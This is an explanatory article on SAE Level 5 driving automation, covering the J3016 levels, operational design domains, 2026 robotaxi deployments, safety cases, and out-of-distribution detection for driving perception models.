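# Level 5 driving automation: assuring a vehicle whose operating domain is the whole real world

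## Driving levels, operating domains and safety cases

Level 5 is the highest level on the scale that engineers, regulators and journalists use to classify driving automation. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself wherever and whenever a typical human driver could, and nobody aboard would have to watch the road or be ready to take over. No such vehicle is in service at the end of 2026. Driverless taxis operate in a growing number of American cities, but each fleet works within limits of place, time and conditions that its operator has set in advance, and the argument for its safety depends on those limits. Because a Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits, an engineer or assessor judging a Level 5 claim cannot rely on them to keep the task manageable.

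SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published the scale in January 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016, sets out six levels, from 0 to 5.

### Who drives, and who takes over

The levels sort systems by how people and machines share two jobs. The first is driving, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or departure time. The second is the fallback, the response when something breaks or conditions exceed what the system can handle. A fallback ends either with a human taking over or with the vehicle in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The usual example is a car stopped on the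 hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, though a stop in lane can also count.

The last column of the table concerns the operating domain, the conditions for which the maker designed the system.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
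| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human user, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Levels 1 and 2 the human is still the driver. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 1. Adding steering makes it Level 2, but the driver must keep watching the road because the system can recognise only some of what happens there. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and SAE International uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for these levels.

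Level 3 and Level 4 differ in whether a person or the system performs the fallback. In one of SAE's examples for Level 3, a traffic-jam system on a freeway meets a crash scene it cannot get round. It alerts the person in the driving seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and that person takes the wheel. In the matching example for Level 4, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help, without any action by its passengers.

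A level describes a system's design. The manufacturer assigns it, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A Level 3 system remains Level 3 even if its user falls asleep at the wheel, because the design still relies on that person for the fallback. A level alone is therefore no evidence that a system drives well. The numbers also do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, and the scheme does not allow fractional levels such as 2.5.

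The trade press uses the levels more loosely than SAE does. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai goes driverless in Las Vegas* uses "Level 2++" for supervised systems that can steer through city streets from origin to destination, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The article cites experts who think a Level 4 service can in some respects be easier to build, since its developers can concentrate on one road network and its traffic. This is consistent with SAE's refusal to rank the levels. However, the article also includes liability for accidents in what defines a level, whereas SAE defines roles technically and leaves liability to the law.

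### The domain as a separate axis

A higher level of driving automation can be an easier job than a lower one, depending on the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of operating conditions for which a driving automation system is designed. These conditions may concern geography, road type, speed, weather, light, time of day, and the presence of lane markings, roadside barriers or the like. Each feature has a single ODD, which may combine many variables, and the feature works as designed only when conditions satisfy all of them at once.

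SAE International treats the operational design domain (ODD) as independent of how driving roles are divided between the human and the system. Cruise control would be Level 1 whether it worked only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, are Level 4. A Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder technical problem, despite its lower level. "Level 4" therefore conveys very little unless the ODD is also stated. SAE calls the combination of a level and an ODD a usage specification.

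The single scale obscures this because SAE combined two axes into one for simplicity. In both of the last two rows of the table, the system drives and handles its own fallback. Level 4 and Level 5 differ only in their ODD, so removing the steering wheel or the driver does not make a vehicle Level 5.

### Las Vegas, noon to ten

For example, Motional, a robotaxi company majority-owned by Hyundai Motor Group, began driverless commercial rides on Uber's network in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026, with fewer than a dozen cars. The service covers the Strip, downtown and shopping districts but not the airport or highways, according to CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. On the Strip, the cars keep to designated pick-up points, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Dnistran's *Hyundai's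 Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* gives the hours at launch as noon to 10 p.m. daily. Motional classes the car as Level 4, which The Korea Times' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* describes as driving without human intervention "under designated conditions".

A trip from a casino to a downtown venue at 3 p.m. is within these limits. The same trip at 11 p.m. is outside them, and so is a ride to the airport at any hour, even if the car could handle both.

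These are the limits of the service, and the ODD behind them may be wider. SAE International notes that manufacturers sometimes define an ODD for business reasons, and Major told Reuters that Motional serves the places where rider demand is high. The operating hours are evidently not based on daylight, since in December the sun sets in Las Vegas before five and the cars spend about half of their working day in the dark. A complete ODD would also have to cover conditions usually left out of a launch announcement, such as rain, dust, speed ranges and road works.

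Motional's remote staff can give a car guidance, for instance to avoid a certain road, but CNA reports that they never drive it. If the design relied, even occasionally, on a remote human to perform the fallback, the system would be Level 3 under SAE's definitions.

A Level 4 vehicle that is about to leave its ODD has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition unless a human chooses to take over driving. A brief lapse in the conditions the ODD requires need not count as leaving it. In one of SAE's examples, a highway system whose ODD requires visible lane lines handles a short faded stretch by following the map or the car in front, and asks the human to take over only if the lines disappear for longer.

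### Out-of-distribution

An ODD is a written list, but the software also has an unwritten boundary that comes from its training. Vehicles recognise cyclists and predict lane changes largely with models that have learned from examples, mostly recordings of earlier drives. The situations in those examples, and how often each kind occurs, make up the training distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data its developers built it on. For example, a fleet that learned to drive in desert sunshine would face distribution shift if it moved to a northern winter.

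A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike some stated reference, so an OOD claim is incomplete unless it names that reference. The reference is often the training data, but it can also be the declared ODD or the model's competence, meaning the situations it can handle. A situation can easily fall inside one of these and outside another. Stilt-walkers crossing the Strip at three in the afternoon would be inside Motional's published limits but might resemble nothing in any company's training data. Highway driving is outside those limits, though a company may well have plenty of highway recordings. A model can also fail on an ordinary-looking scene even though it was trained on thousands of examples.

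### Why safety claims come with conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides a main claim into narrower claims that together should establish it. These rest on evidence such as test results, driving records and analyses of what can break. An assessor works through the argument looking for steps that do not hold.

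For an automated vehicle, the stated environment is normally the operational design domain (ODD), so the safety case's top claim is that the risk of harm stays below a stated level while the vehicle operates within the ODD. Most of the argument supporting this claim depends on that condition.

Engineers use the ODD to decide which hazards to analyse. They can leave out cyclists running red lights for a shuttle that operates behind barriers, and badly judged merges at 70 miles an hour for a taxi that keeps off the highways. The ODD also determines which evidence is relevant. Motional has logged more than a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, some of them with safety operators aboard, and CNA reports that the company would not disclose what share were driverless. Whatever the share, those miles are much stronger evidence about driving in Las Vegas than about driving on a snow-covered street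 in Pittsburgh, where Motional also does development work.

SAE International describes Level 3 and 4 systems as designed to monitor their own ODD limits and to prevent operation beyond them. A safety case can therefore rest on the claims that the vehicle drives safely inside its ODD and that it hands over control or stops at the edge. Neither claim requires evidence of how the vehicle would perform far outside the ODD.

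A Level 5 system has no such limit on its operating domain. It still needs a fallback for a failed sensor or a flooded road that no driver could use. But where a typical human driver could have carried on, its makers can't excuse a failure by saying they didn't design the system for those conditions.

### Where Level 5 came from

Level 5, the level without an ODD, was a late addition. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had drawn up an earlier scheme whose highest category corresponds roughly to today's Level 4. Auto.cz's *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr* dates that scheme to 2012. SAE International says it largely adopted the German levels for its 2014 document and added a sixth, full driving automation, which BASt had not described.

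Gabriel Seiberth, a manager at the engineering company EDAG Group, said Level 5 was added as a hypothetical level, the "logical upper limit of the taxonomy", and that nobody meant carmakers to develop it. He was speaking to the German trade magazine *Automobilwoche*, whose interview Auto.cz summarises.

SAE's text supports much of this. It presents Level 5 as the inverse of Level 0, with a machine rather than a human doing all the driving and no ODD at either level. It imposes no requirements and implies no order in which the levels should reach the market. All of that is consistent with Level 5 having been included to complete the scale. But SAE also gives a practical reason for separating Levels 4 and 5, which is that only a Level 5 vehicle would meet all the needs of a person who cannot drive that an ordinary car meets for a person who can. One of its examples is an owner who sends the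 car to the airport to fetch the family. These passages appear in the 2021 revision and cannot settle what the committee intended in 2014, but they make "hypothetical" too strong a word for what the level has since become. Seiberth's claim that the taxonomy set nobody a product goal is well supported. If he also means that Level 5 had no intended use, that is less well supported.

The Czech site Auto.cz describes a Level 5 car as having no steering wheel or pedals, but SAE allows a Level 5 vehicle to keep them for an owner who sometimes wants to drive. The article also includes off-road driving in Level 5, but SAE's levels cover only roads open to the public.

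Companies adopted the goal anyway, or something near it. According to Auto.cz, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's car project, wanted a working car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2020. That project became Waymo, whose taxis now carry passengers within bounded areas. Seiberth goes further and calls Level 5 technically impossible, but the history of a classification cannot show whether that is true.

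### Where things stand in late 2026

The driverless services now open to the public are Level 4. Waymo's is the largest in the United States, with 4,000 vehicles across 15 cities by The Straits Times's count. *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo at that level and treats Level 5 as not yet achieved. Major told Reuters that she did not think anyone had yet made a Level 4 system profitable.

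No system is recognized as Level 5. Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, so a change would first appear in their claims, and Tesla's come closest to Level 5. Its driverless Robotaxi service ran in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa in September 2026, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Some of the cars are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, but they operate within the same limits. A Tesla executive promised round-the-clock operation soon, though the service would still be limited to certain places.

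The Full Self-Driving software in the cars Tesla sells to private buyers is still labelled "Supervised" in the United States, and Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that the company's own fine print requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road. That requirement makes the system Level 2. Tesla aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the geofenced Robotaxi zones, so the system would still have a restricted ODD (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

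Musk's boldest recent statement was on 22 November 2026, when he wrote that the computer in current Teslas is enough for "superhuman driving", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). That claim is about how well a car might drive, but a Level 5 claim would have to be about where and when it could drive. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, he said Full Self-Driving had 1.7 million paying customers and that he hoped for approval in the European Union and China within the month. Teslarati's account of the meeting, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), contains no claim to Level 5.

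## Turning "drives anywhere" into a claim that can be tested

If a manufacturer claims that its Level 5 vehicle "drives anywhere", an assessor can't test the claim as worded, because it doesn't specify a result that would show it to be false. A car that stops in a blizzard has failed to drive somewhere, but whether it has failed as a Level 5 vehicle depends on how SAE International qualifies its definition. Those qualifications appear in notes, in a table of roles and in a discussion near the end of the document.

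### The edition in force

The current wording dates from April 2021. SAE issued it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists the main changes as a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support.

No later edition has replaced SAE International's 2021 text, but a joint project to revise it began on 8 August 2023. In September 2026 the British Standards Institution listed the text as current but under review. Some of the pressure for change comes from readers who find the scheme unclear. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) examined how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use it, and found a gap between the clarity it offers and what those people understand by it.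 They call for a revision but concede that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose. A Level 5 claim ought to name the edition it relies on, because a new edition could move the Level 5 boundary even if the car stays the same.

### The limits inside "unconditional"

SAE International defines Level 5 as the "sustained and unconditional" performance of the whole driving task and its fallback by the automated driving system (ADS). A note explains that "unconditional" means the ADS can operate the vehicle on-road "anywhere within its region of the world", in all road conditions in which a typically skilled human driver could reasonably operate a conventional vehicle. The design imposes no restrictions on weather, time of day or location, but the note still limits "anywhere" to roads, to a region, and to road conditions that such a driver could reasonably manage.

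"On-road" includes parking areas and private campuses that are open to the public. The claim therefore covers a supermarket car park but not a farm track behind a locked gate.

The "region of the world" is harder to define. SAE concedes that the literal requirement "might otherwise be impossible to achieve", and gives the example of a vehicle that can drive on all roads in the United States but cannot cross into Canada or Mexico for legal or business reasons. Such a vehicle can still be Level 5, even with a geofence at the border, because the limit is not technological. But business reasons can also limit the operational design domain (ODD) of a Level 4 system, and SAE gives no minimum region size that would distinguish the two levels. A company could say that its cars can drive everywhere in the country and stay inside Nevada only because no other state has licensed them. Checking that claim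 requires evidence of how the cars drive outside Nevada, because the geofence alone cannot confirm it.

Under SAE's definition, ODD limits can come from the vehicle's design as well as from its software. A slow passenger pod that is unfit for freeways is therefore not Level 5, even if its software could handle freeway driving.

It is also unclear whether Level 5 includes unmapped roads. One of SAE's examples is a Level 5 vehicle that can operate on all *mapped* roads in the United States that a human driver could navigate. People drive on unmapped roads every day, usually because the roads are too new to appear on maps. If the example sets a limit, Level 5 has a geographical restriction that the note seems to forbid. The example may just be loosely worded, but a manufacturer whose cars depend on detailed maps would benefit from reading it strictly.

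SAE accepts in a note that some conditions would also stop a human driver, such as white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice. A Level 5 vehicle may be unable to complete a trip in these conditions until they clear. SAE's main example for Level 5, however, is a vehicle that completes trips on public roads regardless of the road, traffic and weather along the way, with no exception for these conditions. The note and the example cannot both be literally true. An assessor should follow the note, which is more carefully worded.

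The human driver here is a measure of *domain*. The vehicle must be able to drive wherever and whenever such a person could. This is easily confused with the more familiar use of a human driver as a measure of *performance*. China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires systems to drive at least as safely as a "competent and attentive human driver", according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. A Level 5 safety claim needs both measures, but they can be based on different drivers, because a typically skilled driver is sometimes inattentive and a car should not copy that.

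### A fallback without a trigger

At the onset of unmanageable conditions, the note goes on, a Level 5 ADS performs the fallback, for instance by pulling over and waiting. The table of roles does not provide for this. For Level 4, SAE International lists three occasions on which the system must perform the fallback and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition:

- a relevant system failure
- a user's request
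- an approaching exit from the ODD

For Level 5, the table keeps the failure and the request but drops the ODD exit, since there is no ODD to leave, and adds nothing in its place. The formal definition of fallback has the same gap because it covers only system failures and ODD exits. A white-out is not an ODD exit at Level 5, and it is not a system failure either, because SAE defines a system failure as a malfunction.

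SAE's closing discussion uses looser wording, describing fallback as what happens when an ADS "is unable to continue to perform" the complete driving task, which would cover the storm. The table also lets a Level 5 ADS be engaged in all "driver-manageable" on-road conditions, which is close to defining an ODD. The sensible reading is that the table is incomplete, and that the limit of driver-manageable conditions serves the same purpose for Level 5 as the edge of the ODD does for Level 4. SAE imposes no requirements, so the inconsistency breaks no rule. But if an engineer copied the table into a specification, it would lack an instruction for the car to stop for a flood.

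SAE's table of triggers omits a case that lies between the storm and the breakdown. Suppose a police officer at a crossing is waving traffic through a red light with a torch. A typical driver copes, but the ADS does not, because its model never learned the gesture. Every component is working as built, so there is no malfunction, and the conditions are manageable, so the note's exception does not apply. The vehicle would fall back only under the loose wording in the closing discussion. Engineers could at least try to exclude such crossings from the ODD of a Level 4 vehicle. For a vehicle with no ODD, most of the interesting failures will occur in this situation.

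### Level 5 by declaration

An SAE level describes what a system is designed to do. If a manufacturer designs an ADS to be Level 5 and the car then meets a road on which it cannot operate, SAE International holds that the system does not automatically drop to Level 4. A safety driver does not change a prototype's level either, so a test car with a trained person at the wheel, ready to take over, can be a Level 5 vehicle in development.

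A vehicle can therefore be Level 5 and dangerous. A car designed to drive on every public road, in all weather a person could manage, would be Level 5 even if it ran a red light every hundred miles. Press accounts tend to obscure this by treating the level as a measure of achievement. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference note in the Russian daily, states that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, although under SAE's terms a company could deploy a badly designed Level 5 system at any time.

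An assessor can still check whether the declaration is honest by reading the company's development records. If the requirements never mention gravel, the hazard analysis leaves out freezing weather, and the company has bought no recordings from rural roads, then it has not designed a vehicle to drive everywhere. This check can expose a false declaration, but passing it is not evidence of how well the car drives.

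SAE also doesn't specify how many impassable roads would make the Level 5 label absurd. One is plainly acceptable, but ten thousand would suggest that the design has an unwritten ODD, so a testable claim has to specify the number.

### Three domains

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, sets out how to write an ODD. ISO intended it mainly for Levels 3 and 4, and it covers Level 5 in one sentence, which says that the ODD is unlimited and "operation is possible everywhere". This is a stronger claim than SAE's because it makes no exception for ice or floodwater.

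The document is still useful for Level 5 because ISO separates three things that people ordinarily lump together as a vehicle's "domain". The ODD is a specification of the system. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions the system may meet where its operator deploys it. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment.

A taxi in a desert city shows how the three domains fit together. Suppose its makers designed it for light rain only, which ISO's example puts at less than 2.5 mm an hour. That limit is part of the ODD. The city has a few violent cloudbursts each summer, so they are part of the target operational domain even though the taxi wasn't designed for them. If it is raining at 2 mm an hour on the taxi's street and getting heavier, those conditions are part of the current operational domain. The taxi has to compare them with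 the ODD continuously, and early enough to stop in a suitable place before the rain passes the limit.

ISO is inconsistent about how the target domain and the ODD relate. It says the target domain will often be wider than the ODD, as in the taxi's case. A few lines later it says that one can generally expect the ODD to contain the target domain, and that the target domain can serve as a requirement that every system's ODD must meet. Then it allows that either may contain the other. These statements make more sense if some describe the aim and others describe what happens in practice. A city buying a taxi service wants the ODD to cover its streets, but experience suggests that it never quite will. Where it falls short, ISO asks for additional measures to reduce the risk.

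An unlimited ODD appears to meet the aim before anyone has done any work. Every target domain fits inside it, so the measures for a shortfall never apply. The taxi's constant comparison of current conditions with its ODD also becomes pointless, because the vehicle is inside its ODD whatever the weather. This result is suspect because ISO observes that, in all practical cases, an ODD definition will fail to cover everything that occurs in a target domain. Calling the ODD "unlimited" does not fix that problem, and it removes the list on which someone might have noticed an omission.

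A developer can make the Level 5 claim testable by leaving the ODD unlimited, as the standards require, and putting the detail into the target domain. Nobody can list the conditions of the whole world, but a team can describe the roads and weather of one region and claim that the vehicle handles those. The description can use ISO's headings, which are scenery (roads, junctions, signs, bridges), environmental conditions (weather, dust, light, data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO also has a rule that suits Level 5 well, which is that naming a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. A manufacturer that writes "rainfall" has therefore claimed heavy downpours as well as drizzle, and one that names a zone has claimed everything in the zone except what it expressly excludes.

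### A claim for the United States

The table restates "drives anywhere" as a testable claim for one region. Most of its structure comes from SAE's definition, and some of the detail comes from ISO's headings. The figures are invented for illustration, and anyone making a real claim would have to justify each one.

| Part of the claim | Wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Region | All fifty states, with a geofence at the national borders for legal reasons only | A county left out because the system drives badly there |
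| Roads | Every road open to the public, paved or gravel, with or without lane markings, including roads missing from the vehicle's map | A trip refused because a lane line or a map entry is missing |
| Weather and light | Any hour; rain up to 50 mm an hour, lying snow up to 10 cm, visibility down to 50 m | A stop within these figures with no system failure |
| Reference driver | A licensed, sober driver with five years' experience, new to the road, in the same kind of vehicle on the same tyres | A stop where three quarters of a panel of such drivers would finish the trip |
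| Exceptions | White-out snow, floodwater across the road, glare ice, roads closed by the authorities | Driving on into any of these, or staying parked after they clear |
| Human help | Remote staff may advise the vehicle and never drive it | Advice on more than one trip in 100, or any remote steering or braking |
| Completion | 999 of every 1,000 trips in manageable conditions end at the destination | A lower rate overall, or in any one state or type of road |
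| Safety | Injury crashes stay below a stated rate | A higher rate |

"Drives anywhere" gives an assessor no way to judge how a car handles a January trip from Duluth, Minnesota, to a cabin on a gravel county road, with 8 cm of snow on the ground, no visible markings and 200 metres of visibility. Under the rewritten claim, the trip meets every condition for being inside the domain. If the car pulls over halfway and won't continue in those conditions, that counts against the claim even though nobody has been hurt. If a white-out begins during the trip, pulling over is the right response, and driving on counts against the car.

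The completion row matters because a vehicle that parked at every difficulty would have few serious crashes but could not be said to drive everywhere. Requiring the rate to hold within each state and road type stops a manufacturer from using many easy miles in Phoenix to hide failures on Montana gravel.

SAE does not allow a Level 5 vehicle to have weather limits that come from its design. A vehicle with a 10 cm snow limit is therefore Level 4, with a very large ODD, if 10 cm is the depth the engineers designed for, but it can still be Level 5 if 10 cm is their estimate of what the reference driver can manage. The tests would be identical, but the difference matters if the estimate is wrong. If typical drivers can manage 15 cm, the Level 5 manufacturer still has to deal with the extra 5 cm, while the Level 4 manufacturer has nothing to fix. The test team can measure performance against the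 weather figures, but the driver panel makes the final decision.

ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and beyond it. The rewritten claim leaves a small region beyond the boundary, made up of floods, ice and white-outs. The team would mostly have to stage these conditions in simulation or on a closed track, and the vehicle would pass by stopping safely.

### How much snow a typical driver manages

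Assessors who accepted every row of the table could still disagree about whether a given road is inside the Level 5 domain on a given morning. Suppose 100 drivers, half from Minnesota and half from Florida, try to drive up the same hill under 15 cm of unploughed snow. If 45 of the Minnesotans and 15 of the Floridians reach the top, 60% of the panel succeeds. The hill is then inside the domain if "typically skilled" means that most drivers could manage it, but outside under the table's threshold of three quarters. A panel recruited only in Minnesota would have a 90% success rate, which would put the hill inside the domain under either rule.

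The local panel fits the purpose of Level 5 better than the national one. SAE's practical case for Level 5 concerned people who cannot drive, and a Minnesotan who cannot drive needs to get about in February as the neighbours do, even if Floridians would stay at home in that weather. There is still a case for the national panel, because the region is the whole country and a manufacturer selling one design across it can fairly ask for a national average. Manufacturers will no doubt prefer the national panel, since the local one is harder to satisfy.

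The choice of car matters as much as the choice of people. SAE International defines a "conventional vehicle" as one designed for a person inside to drive during at least part of every trip, and the definition does not mention ground clearance or tyres. A four-wheel-drive pickup on winter tyres can climb a hill that a small hatchback on summer tyres cannot. The table therefore matches the comparison vehicle to the automated one, though a manufacturer could then reduce its own obligations by fitting worse tyres.

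"Reasonably" is harder to test by experiment. Most drivers who enter shallow floodwater may well get across, but entering it may still be foolish. A success rate doesn't measure whether the risk was reasonable, so the panel test also needs a limit on risk, and people disagree more about acceptable risk than about whether a snowy road is drivable. A sensible driver also sometimes decides not to set out, but SAE excludes that decision from the driving task and leaves it to the user. If a passenger who has never driven asks to cross a mountain pass at dusk with a storm forecast for nine, it is unclear both whether a reasonable driver would go and who should make that judgment.

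SAE's definition also allows remote assistants, who advise a vehicle without driving it, among the possible users at Level 5. But a typical driver does not need advice at every set of road works. The table's limit on remote help, one trip in 100, is arbitrary, but without some limit the claim could depend on the skill of the assistants.

Agreeing definitions before the tests start would resolve much of this, but not the deeper problem of using human ability to define a machine's domain. The Level 5 boundary falls where people begin to struggle, with poor visibility or lost grip, but a machine may struggle in very different conditions. Radar may let a car continue through fog that would stop a human driver, yet the same car may fail to recognise a horse in a high-visibility jacket on a clear morning. The boundary marks where failure becomes excusable, but it gives engineers very little guidance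 about where failure is likely.

### The same problem in general-purpose AI

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, applied the ODD to general-purpose AI models in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She argued that developers release these models without a defined operating envelope, and that the number of possible applications makes their risks intractable to assess. She proposed that developers state an ODD first so that assessors can identify hazards and weigh evidence against a particular use. In driving terms, she was asking developers to make Level 4 claims instead of Level 5 ones. The proposal is sound as a condition for assessment, since a hazard analysis has to address a particular use. But an ODD is harder to enforce for a model than for a vehicle. A driverless taxi can check its position against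 a map, while a model that its developer approved for summarising contracts has no comparably simple way to detect that a user has begun to rely on it for medical advice.

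## Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution when nothing lies outside the domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of a Level 5 vehicle has no limits, so almost nothing the vehicle meets is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to that domain. But the vehicle can still meet things its software never learned to handle. Engineers therefore need another reference for deciding which situations are OOD before they can build a component to detect them or collect evidence about them.

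### Four regions

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, set out the problem as a diagram of nested regions:

- W is everything the system could meet.
- C is the ODD, for which the developers have to provide assurance.
- M is the part of C that the model has learned.
- B is the gaps inside M, where the model errs.

A Level 4 vehicle can have problems in three regions of this diagram. Outside C, its makers guarantee nothing, and the vehicle should stop or hand over control. Inside C but outside M, the vehicle should be able to drive, but its developers collected too little data or data with mistakes in it. In B, the developers had the data but didn't use them well in training.

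According to a note beneath the diagram, the ODD at Level 5 covers the real world, so C = W. The area outside C is then empty. The situations that used to fall there still occur on the road, and the model still has not learned them, so they now belong to the untrained part of C, while B stays the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that W held 1,000 kinds of situation and the ODD covered 600 of them. The model has learned 550 of those 600 but errs on 20 of the 550. As a Level 4 vehicle, the car has to stay out of the other 400 kinds, and its safety case has to deal with 70 problem kinds inside the domain (50 untrained and 20 badly learned). If the company relabels the car as Level 5 without changing the software, the 400 excluded kinds become untrained kinds inside the domain, and the safety case has to deal with 470. Real situations can't be counted this way, but the untrained region always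 grows by whatever the ODD used to exclude.

The equation C = W is slightly too strong. Under SAE International's definition, W covers only the roads of the vehicle's region, and C leaves out conditions that would also stop a human driver. A small set of conditions, such as floods, therefore remains outside C, and the vehicle still has to recognise them when it encounters them.

The diagram also simplifies M, since developers often train on data from outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe building a system that detects runways from a landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of their 12,212 synthetic training images, about 64%, fell inside their ODD, and they discarded the rest. A Level 5 developer would not have this reason to discard a road recording, but would also have no list of limits to check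 it against.

### A Chinese sign in two cars

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector in a car developed for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may fall in the untrained part of C. A sign belongs to B if the model misses it because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

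Now suppose the company sells the car worldwide. The Chinese sign is inside C, and if the training set contained no Chinese signs, the sign is a gap in training, like the rare European one. The image is the same as before, but the makers of the European car could deal with it by checking the car's position against a map and keeping it from driving in China, which requires no ability to recognise strange signs. A position check doesn't help the worldwide car, because it is meant to drive in China. Either the company has collected pictures of Chinese signs beforehand, or the software has to detect from the image that the sign is unfamiliar.

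More pictures may not be enough, because a classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. If a Chinese sign has no European counterpart, a model with the European list can't classify it correctly, however clear the image is. The developers would have to add a category and work out how the car should respond to the sign.

An unfamiliar sign doesn't always lead to harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that encounters a new sign requiring drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops. If the network misses the sign, the car may drive into the junction.

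When a Level 4 car misreads a sign, its engineers have to find out whether the car was outside its domain or its model represented the domain badly. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls for methods that can distinguish these two cases. If the domain is the whole world (C = W), the only possible explanation is bad representation, which at least makes the diagnosis easier.

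### Domain, training data and competence

Hodge and colleagues describe both the untrained part of C and region B as OOD with respect to M. This is awkward for B, which lies inside M. The problem arises because M stands for two different sets, the situations that resemble the training data and the situations the model gets right.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate them. They define the in-distribution domain as all inputs from the same distribution as the training data. They define the scope of a model as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the scope is

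D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

The scenes that are unfamiliar to a model only partly overlap with the scenes it fails on. A model may fail on familiar-looking scenes and succeed on unfamiliar ones, for instance by reading a sign correctly at dusk after training only in daylight.

The table compares these two references with the declared domain.

| Reference | Question about a situation | What a team needs | When C = W |
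|---|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | Did the makers design for these conditions? | A written list of limits, and sensors that can measure them | Almost nothing left to check |
| Training data | Does this input resemble what the model learned from? | A fixed record of the data, a measure of likeness and a cut-off | Survives |
| Competence | Is the model's answer right? | True answers for comparison, and a tolerance for error | Survives |

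The declared domain is the easiest of these to check. Dario and colleagues required the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with no more than 10 degrees of roll, and set similar ranges for four other quantities. Software can compare position and attitude readings with these ranges using simple rules that engineers can verify and certify. A Level 5 developer loses most of this check. The team could still compare current conditions with its written description of the target operational domain, but a mismatch would mean that the team had left something out of the description, and the vehicle would still have to drive.

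Dario and colleagues chose a deliberately simple measure of how closely an image resembles the training data. They computed the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of every training image, and fitted a distribution to each property. Their software flags a new image if any of the four values falls beyond a cut-off, such as the outermost 1% of its distribution. This could catch fog or a failing camera, but it would probably miss a stilt-walker on a sunny street, because the image can have ordinary brightness and edges. Whether the stilt-walker counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on which properties the team chose to measure.

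The cut-off is also a choice. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classified 93.7% of test images correctly and made the images steadily brighter. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at twice the original brightness factor, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. No step marks the point where the images stopped belonging to the training distribution. They argue that, strictly speaking, only the training images are unambiguously inside it.

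Competence is precisely defined but hard to observe. Dario and colleagues call the model's scope purely theoretical, since drawing its boundary would require the true answer for every possible input. A team can measure competence on images that people have labelled, but on the road there are no labels, so the vehicle has to infer from indirect signs whether its model is right.

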